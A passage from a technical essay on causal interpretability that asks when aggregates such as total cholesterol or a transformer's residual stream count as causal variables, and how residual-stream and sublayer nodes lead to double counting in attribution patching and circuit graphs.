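The ambiguity can also affect the parts. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of the hours a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which always add up to 24. Over many days, the four numbers will be statistically dependent. A graph in which the person's decision is a common cause of all four could explain this dependence, but it would also imply that we could intervene on each number independently. We can't, because setting each to 7 hours, for example, would make a 28-hour day.

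Nobody can change the hours of work alone, either. An extra hour of work has to come from exercise, sleep or something else, so we can't separate its effect on health from the effect of losing that hour elsewhere. If someone exercises more and works less, it isn't clear whether they intervened on exercise or on work. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that the person's intention can settle this, since people don't always understand their own motives. They conclude that interventions are ill-defined under constraints that hold by definition rather than through a replaceable mechanism.

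This conclusion is right for "one more hour of exercise" but too strong for "one more hour of exercise, taken from work". The second phrase describes a definite change, and an experiment could measure its effect on health. But such experiments can't give us a separate effect for each activity that stays the same whatever the person gives up.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting from actions instead of variables. A researcher first declares some actions elementary, then defines the causal graph so that each elementary action changes the mechanism of only one variable. This makes causal claims definite, but they then depend on the choice of elementary actions. They also consider a simpler option, which is to treat only the controls we can operate as targets of intervention and make no claims about causation among the variables inside the system. They reject it because it leaves what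 happens inside the system unexplained.

### Can an experiment refute the model of the total?

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) use the cholesterol case to examine how a causal model makes predictions that could turn out false. They argue that a model predicts nothing about the world until we say which real actions, such as a diet or a drug, count as which interventions in the model.

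In their simplified version, LDL and HDL vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the heart disease score is 2·LDL − HDL plus noise. Someone who records only the total and the score will see the score rise by 0.5 on average for each unit of the total. A model in which the total causes heart disease, with an effect of 0.5 per unit, fits these observations perfectly.

Now suppose an action raises average LDL by 1. The average total also rises by 1, so the model predicts an average score of 0.5, but the actual average is 2. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a researcher can discover this error by measuring only the total and the score, without knowing about LDL and HDL. This qualifies Spirtes and Scheines' pessimism about randomised trials. A trial alone can't show that its result depends on the method, but it can contradict a prediction based on observational data, and the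 researcher would then know that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

The refutation assumes that raising LDL counts as an intervention on the total. A defender of the model could reply that the experimenter also did something else, and that a proper intervention on the total would have given 0.5. If every failed prediction is explained this way, the model becomes irrefutable, because an action counts as the intervention only if its results match the model's prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-looking requirements for matching actions to interventions together lead to this circular rule. They develop several rules that avoid it by giving up one or more of the requirements. One counts only interventions that make a variable independent of its normal causes, and under this rule the experiment refutes the cholesterol model.

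They add that the same model would be valid under this rule if the set of possible actions were small enough. We can work out one such set from their numbers, in which every action shifts the averages of LDL and HDL by equal amounts. Raising the total by 1 then raises the score by 2·0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, as the model predicts. The observed relationship between the total and the score reflects an equal mixture of LDL and HDL, so it predicts the effects of actions that change both equally. For their larger set of actions, they conclude that no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid unless we accept the circular rule.

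Another of their examples shows that an aggregate can have a definite effect if there is a default method of setting it. A person can stand at one of three places on the left or three on the right, and two of the places on the left bring a reward. A model that records only the side gives "go left" a two-thirds chance of reward. That is correct if going left means picking one of the three left places at random, but wrong if it means walking to the nearest one, which has no reward. The default method therefore has to come from outside the model.

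### The same-effect test

An aggregate is safe to set when every way of realising the setting has the same effect on the outcome being studied. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate. They change the probabilities in their first example so that a Medium total gives a 0.3 chance of heart disease whether it is LDL or HDL that is High. A researcher can then set the total to Medium without knowing how the drug works.

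A total can pass the test for one outcome and fail it for another. In the revised example, the total still has no determinate effect on the disease caused by HDL, because that disease depends on HDL and not on the total. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a total is a legitimate cause without specifying the outcome.

If the outcome is linear in the parts and the parts can vary freely, the total passes only if all its parts have the same effect per unit. More generally, it passes if the outcome depends on the parts only through their sum, even if that dependence is nonlinear. Spirtes and Scheines point out that such cases are ruled out by faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference that every statistical independence in the data follows from the shape of the causal graph and not from an exact coincidence among the numbers. They weaken the assumption to allow determinate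 effects. Exactly equal effects would be a surprising coincidence for two kinds of cholesterol, but they are guaranteed in a system that adds two quantities and passes on only the sum.

Rubenstein and colleagues suggest relaxing their definition so that a slightly inaccurate coarse model could be acceptable. Under that relaxation, parts with almost equal effects can be replaced by their total only if they can't make large changes that cancel in the total. Suppose two parts have effects of 2 and 1.9 per unit. If only one part moves, raising the total by 1 raises the outcome by about 2. But if the first part rises by 100 and the second falls by 99, the total still rises by 1 and the outcome rises by 11.9.

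The test can also guide the choice of an aggregate. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) starts from the detailed states and groups those that have the same causal effect. These groups become the values of the new variable. For the invented risk score, this method would produce 2·LDL − HDL, not the total. A person with 3 units of LDL and 1 of HDL would be in the same group as someone with 4 and 3, because both have a risk score of 5, even though their totals are 4 and 7.

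When there are too many detailed states to check, a researcher can sample them. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that takes each setting of the coarse variables and randomly draws a detailed state compatible with it. The researcher can then compare the detailed model's results with the coarse model's prediction. A clear mismatch is enough to reject the coarse model, but a run of matches is weaker evidence, since the sample may have missed states that behave differently.

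Passing the test doesn't make it safe to set the total and its parts together. In one of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples, two parts have equal effects on an outcome. The first part is always 1 and the second varies at random. In the detailed model, a researcher can clamp the second part at 0 and then, keeping it clamped, clamp the first at 0 too. In the coarse model, these steps correspond to setting the total to 1 and then to 0. The coarse model predicts the outcome of each step correctly, but in it the second step undoes the first instead of adding to it, as it does in the detailed model. This breaks the third condition for an exact transformation. When the parts have equal effects, we can set the total without specifying the value of each part, but we still can't hold the total fixed while changing one part unless another part changes to compensate.

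## Is the residual stream a variable of its own or only a sum?

Setting a total seems safe in a transformer layer, because the layer adds several vectors and passes on only their sum. Whether one graph can contain both the total and its parts still depends on what the node r1 in the toy model stands for.

"r1" could stand for a tensor, an array of numbers that the program computes from r0, a and p and then passes to the later layers (the tensor reading), or it could just be a name for r0 + a + p (the sum reading).

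### The tensor reading

On the tensor reading, the addition is a step in a program, and a researcher can override it like any other step. Before the next layer runs, the researcher can overwrite r1 with 3.1 while leaving r0 at 1, a at 0.5 and p at 0.6. Those three numbers still add up to 2.1, but the later layers receive 3.1, so y is 3.1. This doesn't contradict arithmetic, because r1 no longer holds the result of the addition.

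The four variables therefore meet Woodward's condition of independent fixability. The model is also modular, since the equations for a, p and y work as they did before. The constraint here holds through a mechanism that someone could replace, so Janzing and Garrido Mejia's objection to the 24-hour day, that its constraint holds only by definition, does not apply.

Recent causal accounts of interpretability mostly treat activations in this way. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that replaces the representation at a chosen layer with a fixed value and leaves the rest of the computation intact. Asiaee lists residual-stream locations, heads and neurons among the things a researcher might copy from one run into another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)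 describes variables as the nodes of a computation graph that store intermediate results, and treats the hidden ones as vectors of real numbers. The residual stream after a layer fits all these descriptions.

By the same accounts, researchers should say more about a variable than that code can overwrite it. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify what quantity each claim is about, which interventions would reveal that quantity, and which explanations fit the evidence equally well. Asiaee adds that a score from such experiments is an average over a chosen population of interventions, so changing the population changes the claim. For example, swapping each coordinate of a representation with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5.

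For r1, a researcher would at least have to say whether "set r1 to 3.1" means overwriting the tensor or changing something upstream until the sum is 3.1. But a graph could meet all these requirements and still contain both a total and its parts, so the requirements don't determine whether the residual stream is a variable of its own or only a sum.

### The sum reading

If the residual stream is only a sum, r1 can't be 3.1 when its parts add up to 2.1. To set the total, a researcher first has to disconnect at least one of its parts, as in the cholesterol model of Beckers and colleagues.

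The way Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream supports this reading. They call it a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and they show how to remove it from the description altogether. If we multiply the weights with which one layer writes to the stream by the weights with which a later layer reads from it, we get "virtual weights" that connect the two layers directly. Suppose, in a one-number model, that the attention block multiplies an internal result by 2 when it writes and a later layer multiplies the stream by 3 when it reads. The virtual weight between them is 6, and we can calculate what the later layer receives from attention without mentioning the stream. (This leaves out normalisation.)

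Elhage and colleagues prefer this description for a practical reason. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. They expect a vector that carries so much information in so few dimensions to be unusually hard to interpret, so they try to separate the messages passing through it.

However, being able to write a vector as a sum doesn't show that it is only a sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that even in a network without a residual stream, each activation can be written as a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. Nobody would conclude from this that the activation isn't a variable. The comparison is imperfect, though, because that sum is the same vector as the latest layer's output, and a graph wouldn't need nodes for both.

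The sum reading can also accommodate a run in which the researcher overwrites r1. Replacing 2.1 with 3.1 has the same effect on later layers as adding 1, so we can write

r1 = r0 + a + p + u

where u is whatever the researcher adds. It is 0 in a normal run and 1 in this one. Many real experiments already take this form, because researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream. The stream is still the sum of everything added to it, and the researcher's contribution is one more part.

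With u in the graph, the two readings give the same value for every number the program will compute, but they still differ on which variables can be set independently. On the sum reading, r0, a, p and u can each be set separately, but r1 can't be set independently of those four.

### Does the code settle the question?

Ordinary transformer code stores the residual stream, which seems to favour the tensor reading. But circuit researchers also routinely treat each attention head's output vector as a node, and ordinary code never computes these vectors separately. It stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by a single matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to computing a separate output vector for each head and adding the vectors.

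A programmer could also rewrite the model so that r1 disappears. Each later layer would add up the embedding and all the earlier outputs. The model would give the same predictions apart from rounding, but there would be no single tensor to overwrite. To reproduce the effect of overwriting r1, a researcher would have to make the same change to the sum in every later layer.

The tensor reading therefore depends on choosing a description of the model in which the sum appears once. The model's structure is a good reason for this choice, because in both versions of the program, later layers depend on the earlier outputs only through their sum.

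Most sums we could define don't have this property. For example, if a researcher raises the sum of the attention outputs of layers 3 and 9 by changing layer 3, layers 4 to 8 respond, but they don't if the researcher changes layer 9 instead. The effect on the model's prediction can then depend on how the researcher raises the sum, as it does with total cholesterol. Storing this sum in the code wouldn't make it a useful variable, because no layer would read it.

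### Does the residual stream pass the same-effect test?

In the toy model, there are several ways to raise r1 from 2.1 to 3.1, and r1 passes the test if they all lead to the same y:

| How r1 reaches 3.1 | r0 | a | p | r1 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite r1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Set p | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Set a and let p respond | 1 | 1.21 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Set r0 and let a and p respond | 1.48 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

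The values in the last two rows are rounded. Since p is 0.4·(1 + a), r1 is 1.4·(1 + a), which equals 3.1 when a is about 1.21. This gives the third row.

The output is 3.1 in every row, and it would still be the same in every row if y were a complicated nonlinear function of r1, because the later computation receives only r1. In causal terms, r1 screens off r0, a and p from y. Once we know r1, knowing how it was produced doesn't help us predict y. Total cholesterol, by contrast, doesn't screen off LDL and HDL from heart disease, because each affects the heart separately.

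The value of r1 doesn't determine which upstream nodes changed. When r1 is 3.1, the MLP output p could be 0.6, 1.6 or 0.89. Setting r1 to 3.1 has a definite effect on y, but it determines p only if we also know how r1 was set. On the tensor reading, overwriting r1 leaves p at 0.6, because the program has already computed p.

Real transformers have the same property, with one vector per token position in place of the single number. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, call it the residual Markov property. The residual stream vectors at any one layer, across all positions so far, determine the probabilities for the next token, "independent of how that state was produced". The paper's proof is that the attention block and the MLP each use only the stream and fixed weights, so the stream entering a layer determines the stream leaving it. Repeating this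 step up to the last layer gives the result.

They also tested it by activation patching. They ran a small model, SmolLM2-135M, on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual stream at one layer with the stream from "What is the capital of Australia?". The patched model answered "Canberra", with probabilities identical to those of the Australian run. This happened at each of the 30 layers, and a similar test on Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same result at all 24 layers.

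This result was expected, because after the patch the program carries out exactly the calculations of the Australian run. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the code matches the description of the architecture. Patching the whole stream transfers the entire behaviour at every layer, so researchers can't use it to find out what a particular layer does.

Qasim and colleagues wanted to save memory when running models and weren't asking what counts as a causal variable. They don't claim that the full residual stream passes Spirtes and Scheines's test, but that is a short inference from the property they describe. If the stream determines the prediction however it came about, every way of producing a given stream must lead to the same prediction.

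Screening off guarantees that later sublayers respond in the same way however a change to the stream came about, but the effect may still be hard to predict. Adding a vector to the stream at one layer doesn't simply shift the stream by the same vector several layers later. The later sublayers respond nonlinearly, mainly because of the MLPs and the normalisation (see the note on linearity).

The property also depends on the architecture. Some models save memory by sharing attention keys and values (the vectors through which one position reads from another) across several layers. If layer 10 reuses keys and values from layer 5, it has access to earlier information that doesn't pass through the stream after layer 7, so that stream no longer screens off everything before it.

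### Where to cut the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) reach the same conclusion in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, though they ask a different question, namely when a network's internal state contains a model of the world. To answer it, they need to split the network into a part that produces the state and a part that uses it. In an appendix on transformers, they explain that the split has to come after the addition and that the state has to include the vectors at every token position.

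The toy model shows why the state must come after the addition. Suppose a researcher clamps p at 0.6 and treats it as the state. If r0 then rises from 1 to 2, a rises to 1 and r1 becomes 2 + 1 + 0.6 = 3.6. The output has changed although p hasn't, because r0 and a reach it without going through the MLP.

Every position must be included because attention in later layers reads from all of them. After the last layer, the final position is enough. Li and colleagues discuss earlier experiments on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers edited the model's internal representation of the board only at the last token. Editing one layer had some effect, but editing several worked better. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier token positions, which still held the original board and passed it to later layers.

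This explanation is plausible, but an edit to the board representation changes only some directions of the last token's vector, so later layers might instead recover the original board from the rest of it. Li and colleagues compare the stream to scratch paper on which several layers write and read the world model. Under either explanation, the edit didn't replace the whole state, so the screening-off argument doesn't apply to it.

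Even within one layer, two interventions can produce the same r1 at one position but different predictions. Raising p at position 5 changes r1 only there, because the MLP works on one position at a time. Raising r0 at position 5 also affects the attention outputs at later positions, and so changes r1 at those positions too. Fixing r1 at every position removes the difference in predictions.

### Tokens the model has not yet written

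When a model generates text, it adds a new position after choosing a token and runs that position through all its layers. At each layer, the new position attends to the keys and values of the earlier ones. The layer computes those keys and values from the residual stream that enters it.

Two interventions that set the stream after layer 10 to the same values at every existing position give the same probabilities for the next token, but they can give different probabilities for later tokens. To predict those, the model runs each new position through layers 1 to 10, where it attends to the old positions' keys and values. Overwriting the stream after layer 10 leaves these keys and values unchanged. Producing the same stream by altering an output in layer 3 may change them in layers 4 to 10.

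Qasim and colleagues' proposition covers only the next token. They also generated 30 tokens with six models, with and without stored keys and values, and got identical text each time. This experiment doesn't test the case above, because the runs without stored keys and values reprocessed the text at every step, with no edit to the stream. It shows that a model can recompute its keys and values from the text, not that the stream at one middle layer determines them in the layers below.

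Generation adds no further problem for a and p in the toy layer. The layer computes its keys and values from r0, before either output exists, so the effect on later tokens is the same whether a or p raised r1. Generation does add a problem when the change comes from r0, or when a graph connects a residual-stream node to sublayers many layers earlier.

### A single feature is not the whole stream

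Circuit graphs like those Marks and colleagues build contain individual features, not whole vectors, and a feature can fail the test that the whole stream passes. For example, a residual stream might have two coordinates, s and t. One feature's activation equals s, and the later layers compute y = s + 2t. The attention output points along (1, 0.5) and the MLP output along (1, −0.5).

| How the feature rises by 1 | Change in s | Change in t | Change in y |
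|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 along the feature's direction | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Increase the attention output | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Increase the MLP output | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The feature rises by the same amount each time, but the effects on y differ, as with total cholesterol. The whole vector still screens off its sources, because s and t together determine y. The feature alone doesn't screen them off, because a change in a sublayer's output usually moves the stream in other directions too.

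Clamping the feature directly increases y by 1. This is the effect of moving the stream along this direction and leaving everything else alone, and it doesn't predict what will happen when the attention block raises the same feature. A graph with an arrow from an attention feature to a residual-stream feature, and another from there to the output, can lead readers to combine the two effects as if the clamping result did predict this.

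Clamping has a further complication when feature directions overlap. An SAE has more features than the stream has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If two directions of length one have an inner product of 0.6, adding 1 along the first also adds 0.6 to the amount of the second that a simple linear readout would find. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse this interference. They compare the output that a perfectly isolated change to one feature would produce with the output the model actually produces. In their idealised linear model of features, the average squared difference is at most

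½·C·(B + δ²·S)

Here δ is the size of the change, and B measures the interference before the intervention. S is the sum of the squared inner products between one feature's direction and every other feature's direction, averaged over features. C depends on how strongly features affect the output.

A standard lower bound on overlap, which Miller and colleagues cite, implies that S is at least the number of features per dimension minus one. That is 7 for an SAE with eight features per dimension and 63 for one with 64. These figures overstate the problem for real SAEs, whose thresholds keep most weakly matching features at zero, but the bound still means that no choice of directions can remove the overlap entirely.

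Training can reduce the interference. Miller and colleagues penalised overlap while fine-tuning an SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, then fine-tuned the model around it. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a word problem about writing letters. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still gave the right answer, 624 pages. They report that the penalty made interventions more isolated without reducing accuracy on maths problems.

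This is encouraging for anyone who wants to set features one at a time, but the researchers adapted the model to its SAE, whereas circuit studies usually explain a model without changing it. Perpendicular directions also would not make a feature screen off its sources. In the two-coordinate example, s and t are already perpendicular, and the effect of raising the feature still depends on which sublayer raised it.

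Joshi and colleagues make a related point about concepts. We can't test whether a model's representation of sentiment varies independently of topic unless we see cases in which one changes without the other. A clamp can create such a case artificially, but a researcher has to change the model's own attention and MLP outputs to find out whether they ever create one.

A graph recovers the screening-off property only if its nodes determine the whole vector. If it includes every residual-stream feature and the error term at a layer, at all positions, their values determine what the later layers receive for the next token. The complete graphs that Marks and colleagues start from have these nodes at each layer. The circuits they extract keep at most a few hundred nodes, so in an ordinary run, the residual-stream features in a circuit determine only part of the vector.

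## What exactly is counted twice?

"Double counting" can mean three mistakes: adding total effects along a causal chain, crediting one path to two edges, or listing one quantity as two nodes. All three are easy to make in a graph that mixes residual-stream and sublayer nodes, but they have different causes and harmful consequences.

### Adding total effects along a chain

Setting each node of the toy model to zero in turn gives its total effect. The last column of the table shows how much each node contributes directly to r1.

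| Node set to zero | y afterwards | Drop in y | Direct contribution to r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1 |
| a | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| p | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| r1 | 0 | 2.1 | – |
| Sum | | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The drops add up to 5.5, although y was originally only 2.1. Each drop is correct, and removing either r0 or r1 alone would leave no output. The only mistake is adding the drops, because a cause and its effect can each carry the whole influence.

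*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) works through the simplest case, a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y. X has no direct effect on Y, so its indirect effect equals its total effect. *Scaling Causal Mediation for Complex Systems* (2025) reports that several intermediate variables in series each have the same indirect effect, and compares them to gates along a water channel. Closing any one of ten gates stops all the water, but a channel with ten gates doesn't carry ten times as much water as a channel with one.

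According to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), people can be more inclined to call the last link of a causal chain a cause than the first. Total effects don't have to differ between links in this way. For example, r0 and r1 both score 2.1.

The residual-stream nodes cause most of the excess in the toy model. The total effects of a and p add up to 1.3, but the two outputs contribute only 1.1 to r1. The extra 0.2 is the part of the attention output's influence that passes through the MLP, which is counted in both scores.

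The direct contributions, 1 + 0.5 + 0.6, add up correctly because they are the terms of the sum that makes up r1. A node's total effect, by contrast, is how much y would change without that node. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a similar difference with three authors who each add a section to a document in turn. If each section is 100 words long, the successive drafts have 100, 200 and 300 words. Adding up the drafts gives 600 words, twice the length of the finished document, because later drafts repeat the earlier sections. The residual stream is like the draft, and the sublayer outputs are like the sections.

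Janzing and colleagues consider both ways of measuring influence legitimate. In their example, a document's third author wrote only one section but could have changed the other two. They propose a measure of a node's "intrinsic" contribution, meaning what it adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. Formally, the measure counts only variation that enters the system at that node. In the toy model, r0 fully determines a and p, so the measure would give r0 all the credit rather than giving 1, 0.5 and 0.6. Likewise, in a transformer without internal randomness, all the credit would go to the input text.

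### Which scores can we add?

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to edges and requires the credits of the edges crossing any cut to add up to the whole change in the output. A cut divides the graph into an upstream part containing the inputs and a downstream part containing the output. In a linear model like the toy one, an edge's credit is the amount that the influence passing along it contributes to y.

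| Nodes upstream of the cut | Credits of the edges that cross it | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | r0→a 0.7, r0→p 0.4, r0→r1 1 | 2.1 |
| r0, a | r0→p 0.4, r0→r1 1, a→p 0.2, a→r1 0.5 | 2.1 |
| r0, a, p | r0→r1 1, a→r1 0.5, p→r1 0.6 | 2.1 |
| r0, a, p, r1 | r1→y 2.1 | 2.1 |

Adding the credits of all seven edges gives 5.5 again, because every path from r0 to y has more than one edge and is counted once for each. A node's total effect is the sum of the credits of its outgoing edges, which for a is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

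*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticizes Shapley Flow because the features' credits don't add up to the total change. A method can make them add up only by dividing credit between causes and their effects. Wang and colleagues object that a feature then looks less important simply because the graph also includes variables downstream of it. For example, if r0 and r1 shared the 2.1 equally, each would get 1.05. Adding a node for an exact copy of r1 would reduce each share to 0.7, even though the model's computation hadn't changed. This is a serious drawback for circuit graphs, where the number of residual-stream nodes depends on how many layers have SAEs.

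Nonlinearity can also stop scores from adding up, even across a single cut. Wang and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, removing just one doesn't change the output, so each seems to have no effect. To address this, they average an edge's effect over the different orders in which the edges could be switched on. This problem comes from interaction between causes, and it can occur in a graph with no totals.

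### Attribution patching

Measuring the toy effects takes one run per node, which is impractical for a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The usual shortcut is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast approximation to activation patching:

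estimated effect = (node's value on the other input − its value on this input) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes when the node's value changes slightly. If the node is a vector, the researcher multiplies coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. One run on each input gives the values, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every node.

In the toy model, the gradients of y are 2.1 for r0, 1.4 for a, 1 for p and 1 for r1. If the comparison value is zero, the changes in activation are −1, −0.5, −0.6 and −2.1. Multiplying each gradient by the matching change gives −2.1, −0.7, −0.6 and −2.1, which are exactly the measured effects because the toy model is linear.

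The gradient for a is 1.4, not 1, because the backward pass includes the route through the MLP. Attribution patching therefore estimates total effects, and its scores overlap in the same way. Nanda notes that we can add the scores of attention heads in the same layer, but not those of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8.

The accuracy of the estimates is a separate issue from double counting. When Nanda tested attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, it worked well for attention heads and most layer outputs, but badly for whole residual-stream vectors and the first MLP. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the nonlinear response of later layers. Its correction uses second derivatives and reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead measures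 a few effects exactly and uses the errors in those estimates to adjust the rest. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

Better estimates don't make it safe to add total effects. The toy estimates have no error, and they still add up to 5.5. Zhang and Wang prove a limit on how far the sum of their partly corrected estimates can be from the sum of the true single-node effects. This limits estimation error, but for nodes in a chain, even the true sum isn't the effect of removing them all at once.

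### Crediting one path to two edges

Edge scores can be wrong even if nobody adds them up. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that patching a node changes what every later node receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes what only one node receives. In the toy model, patching the edge from a to p gives the MLP an attention output of 0 while the final addition still uses 0.5, which lowers y by 0.2. Patching the edge from a to r1 lowers y by 0.5. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates edge effects from gradients, using the same two forward runs and one backward pass.

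The mistake comes from using a total derivative as the strength of a direct edge. A total derivative includes every path between two nodes. To calculate it, we multiply the derivatives along each path and add the products, as *Beyond DAGs* (2019) sets out for causal graphs in general. Four paths lead from r0 to r1:

| Path | Product of derivatives |
|---|---|
| r0→r1 | 1 |
| r0→a→r1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
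| r0→p→r1 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| r0→a→p→r1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Total derivative | 2.1 |

The skip connection, which carries the stream past the sublayers unchanged, contributes only 1 of the 2.1. If the researcher labels the edge from r0 to r1 with 2.1, that label includes the 1.1 already counted on the edges through a and p. The edges into r1 then add up to 2.1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 3.2, although r1 is only 2.1.

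The edge from a to r1 has the same problem to a smaller degree. Its total derivative is 1.4, of which 0.4 goes through the MLP. If we correct neither edge, the sum at r1 is 2.1 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.4.

With node effects, each number is correct and only their sum is wrong. Here, the edge label of 2.1 is itself wrong if the edge represents a direct effect, because the direct effect is only 1. The label would be correct in a graph without a and p.

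An uncorrected score can even create an arrow where there is no direct connection. Suppose an MLP feature responds to one residual-stream feature and switches on a different one after the layer, and this is the only route between them. The total derivative between the two residual-stream features is nonzero, so an uncorrected graph has a direct arrow between them as well as the two arrows through the MLP feature. A reader would wrongly expect some influence to remain after clamping the MLP feature. To avoid this, Marks and colleagues subtract the paths through intermediate nodes when they score edges between successive residual-stream layers.

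### Listing one quantity as two nodes

Sometimes a residual-stream feature only carries a sublayer feature forward. Pythia-70M has six layers, numbered 0 to 5. Suppose its MLP in layer 2 writes a feature for plural subjects, and no other sublayer reads or changes that direction before the final prediction. The residual-stream SAEs after layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 may each learn a feature for it. The MLP feature and its four copies are then five nodes in the graph for the same quantity. If removing the MLP feature lowers the output measure by 0.3, removing any one of the copies also lowers it by 0.3, and the five scores add up to 1.5.

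On the tensor reading, the copies are still separate variables. A researcher can clamp the feature after layer 4 without changing what the MLP wrote in layer 2. But from finding the copy we learn only that the information was still there, not that the model computed anything new. Janzing and colleagues discuss inserting an exact copy between a cause and its effect. They think this should always be possible in a physical system, because we can inspect a signal just after it leaves its source. The copy has no intrinsic contribution, and inserting it doesn't change the original's intrinsic contribution, but the copy's total effect is as large as the original's.

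When several sublayers contribute to a residual-stream feature, it represents a combination that no single sublayer feature represents, so it isn't a repeat in this sense. For example, two weak sublayer outputs can together switch on a residual-stream feature.

Repeats inflate circuit size, which researchers often use to measure how simple an explanation is. Marks and colleagues compare their Pythia-70M circuits of about 100 nodes with neuron circuits, which needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of the model's performance. Both kinds of circuit include nodes from the residual stream and the sublayers, so both counts may include repeats. Repeats are unlikely to account for a fifteenfold difference on their own, so the comparison probably holds. But we can't treat 100 nodes as 100 separate pieces of computation without knowing how often different SAEs learn the same direction. Researchers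 have begun to measure this.

### Shares and rankings

Overlap among total effects makes shares of an effect hard to interpret. The MLP output makes up 29% of r1 (0.6 of 2.1), but only 11% of the summed total effects (0.6 of 5.5). Adding another residual-stream node with an effect of 2.1 would reduce the latter share to 8%. The MLP's apparent share therefore depends on how many other nodes the researcher chose to measure.

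Marks and colleagues use sums of this kind to summarize their 86-node circuit. They shade each group of nodes by the sum of its estimated effects, and at least one group contains nodes from successive layers. The shading shows roughly where the large scores are, but a group may look darker because it contains more nodes from the same causal chain.

They also observe that error terms account for a smaller proportion of the total effect in circuits found with better SAEs, and they suggest using this to judge SAE quality. If the "total" is a sum over all nodes, the proportion depends partly on the graph. Suppose the SAE on an MLP output misses some information, which ends up in that SAE's error term. If the residual-stream SAEs in the next three layers capture the information as features, it counts once as error and three times as features. If they miss it too, it counts four times as error.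 Comparing two sets of SAEs at the same locations could still be informative, but a figure such as "errors account for 20% of the effect" would have no clear meaning.

Using one threshold for every node creates a different problem. Even when every score is correct, it tends to keep nodes where contributions collect and remove the nodes that supply them. In the toy model, a threshold of 1 keeps r0 and r1 and removes both sublayers, so the circuit includes the stream before and after the layer but neither of the computations that changed it. The same can happen with features. If three sublayer features each add 0.04 to the output measure through one residual-stream feature, that feature scores about 0.12. The threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for their case study would keep the residual-stream feature and remove all three of its sources.

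Rankings also depend on which effect the researcher uses. Attention ranks above the MLP by total effect (0.7 against 0.6), but below it by direct contribution (0.5 against 0.6). *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes a much larger discrepancy in Chinchilla. The researchers picked 45 nodes with a high direct effect on the answers to multiple-choice questions, and planned to keep only those that also had a high total effect, since later nodes can cancel what earlier ones write. When the correct answer was B, almost all the nodes had a negative total effect. The effects also varied so much between prompts that the researchers abandoned the filter.

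Such cancellation can also make total effects understate a node's part in the computation. If the MLP in the toy model removed the attention output, so that p = −a, attention would contribute 0.5 directly but have a total effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues found similar cancellation in some of the nodes that attribution patching had wrongly ranked as unimportant. For one node, the direct effect was about 12 times the total effect.

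### When overlap does no harm

Double counting doesn't matter if the researcher only wants to know whether a particular node makes a difference. Setting a to zero lowers y by 0.7 whether or not the graph also contains r1 or a dozen copies of it. To find important nodes, Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to estimate each node's effect, rank the nodes by that estimate, then check them one at a time with activation patching, starting at the top. Repeated nodes lengthen the list and waste some checks, but they don't change any check's result.

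Overlap also doesn't inflate the usual score for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, because the score comes from running the whole circuit at once rather than adding up its nodes' effects. To calculate it, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average value, run the model, and compare its performance with the full model's.

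## How often do residual-stream and sublayer features repeat each other?

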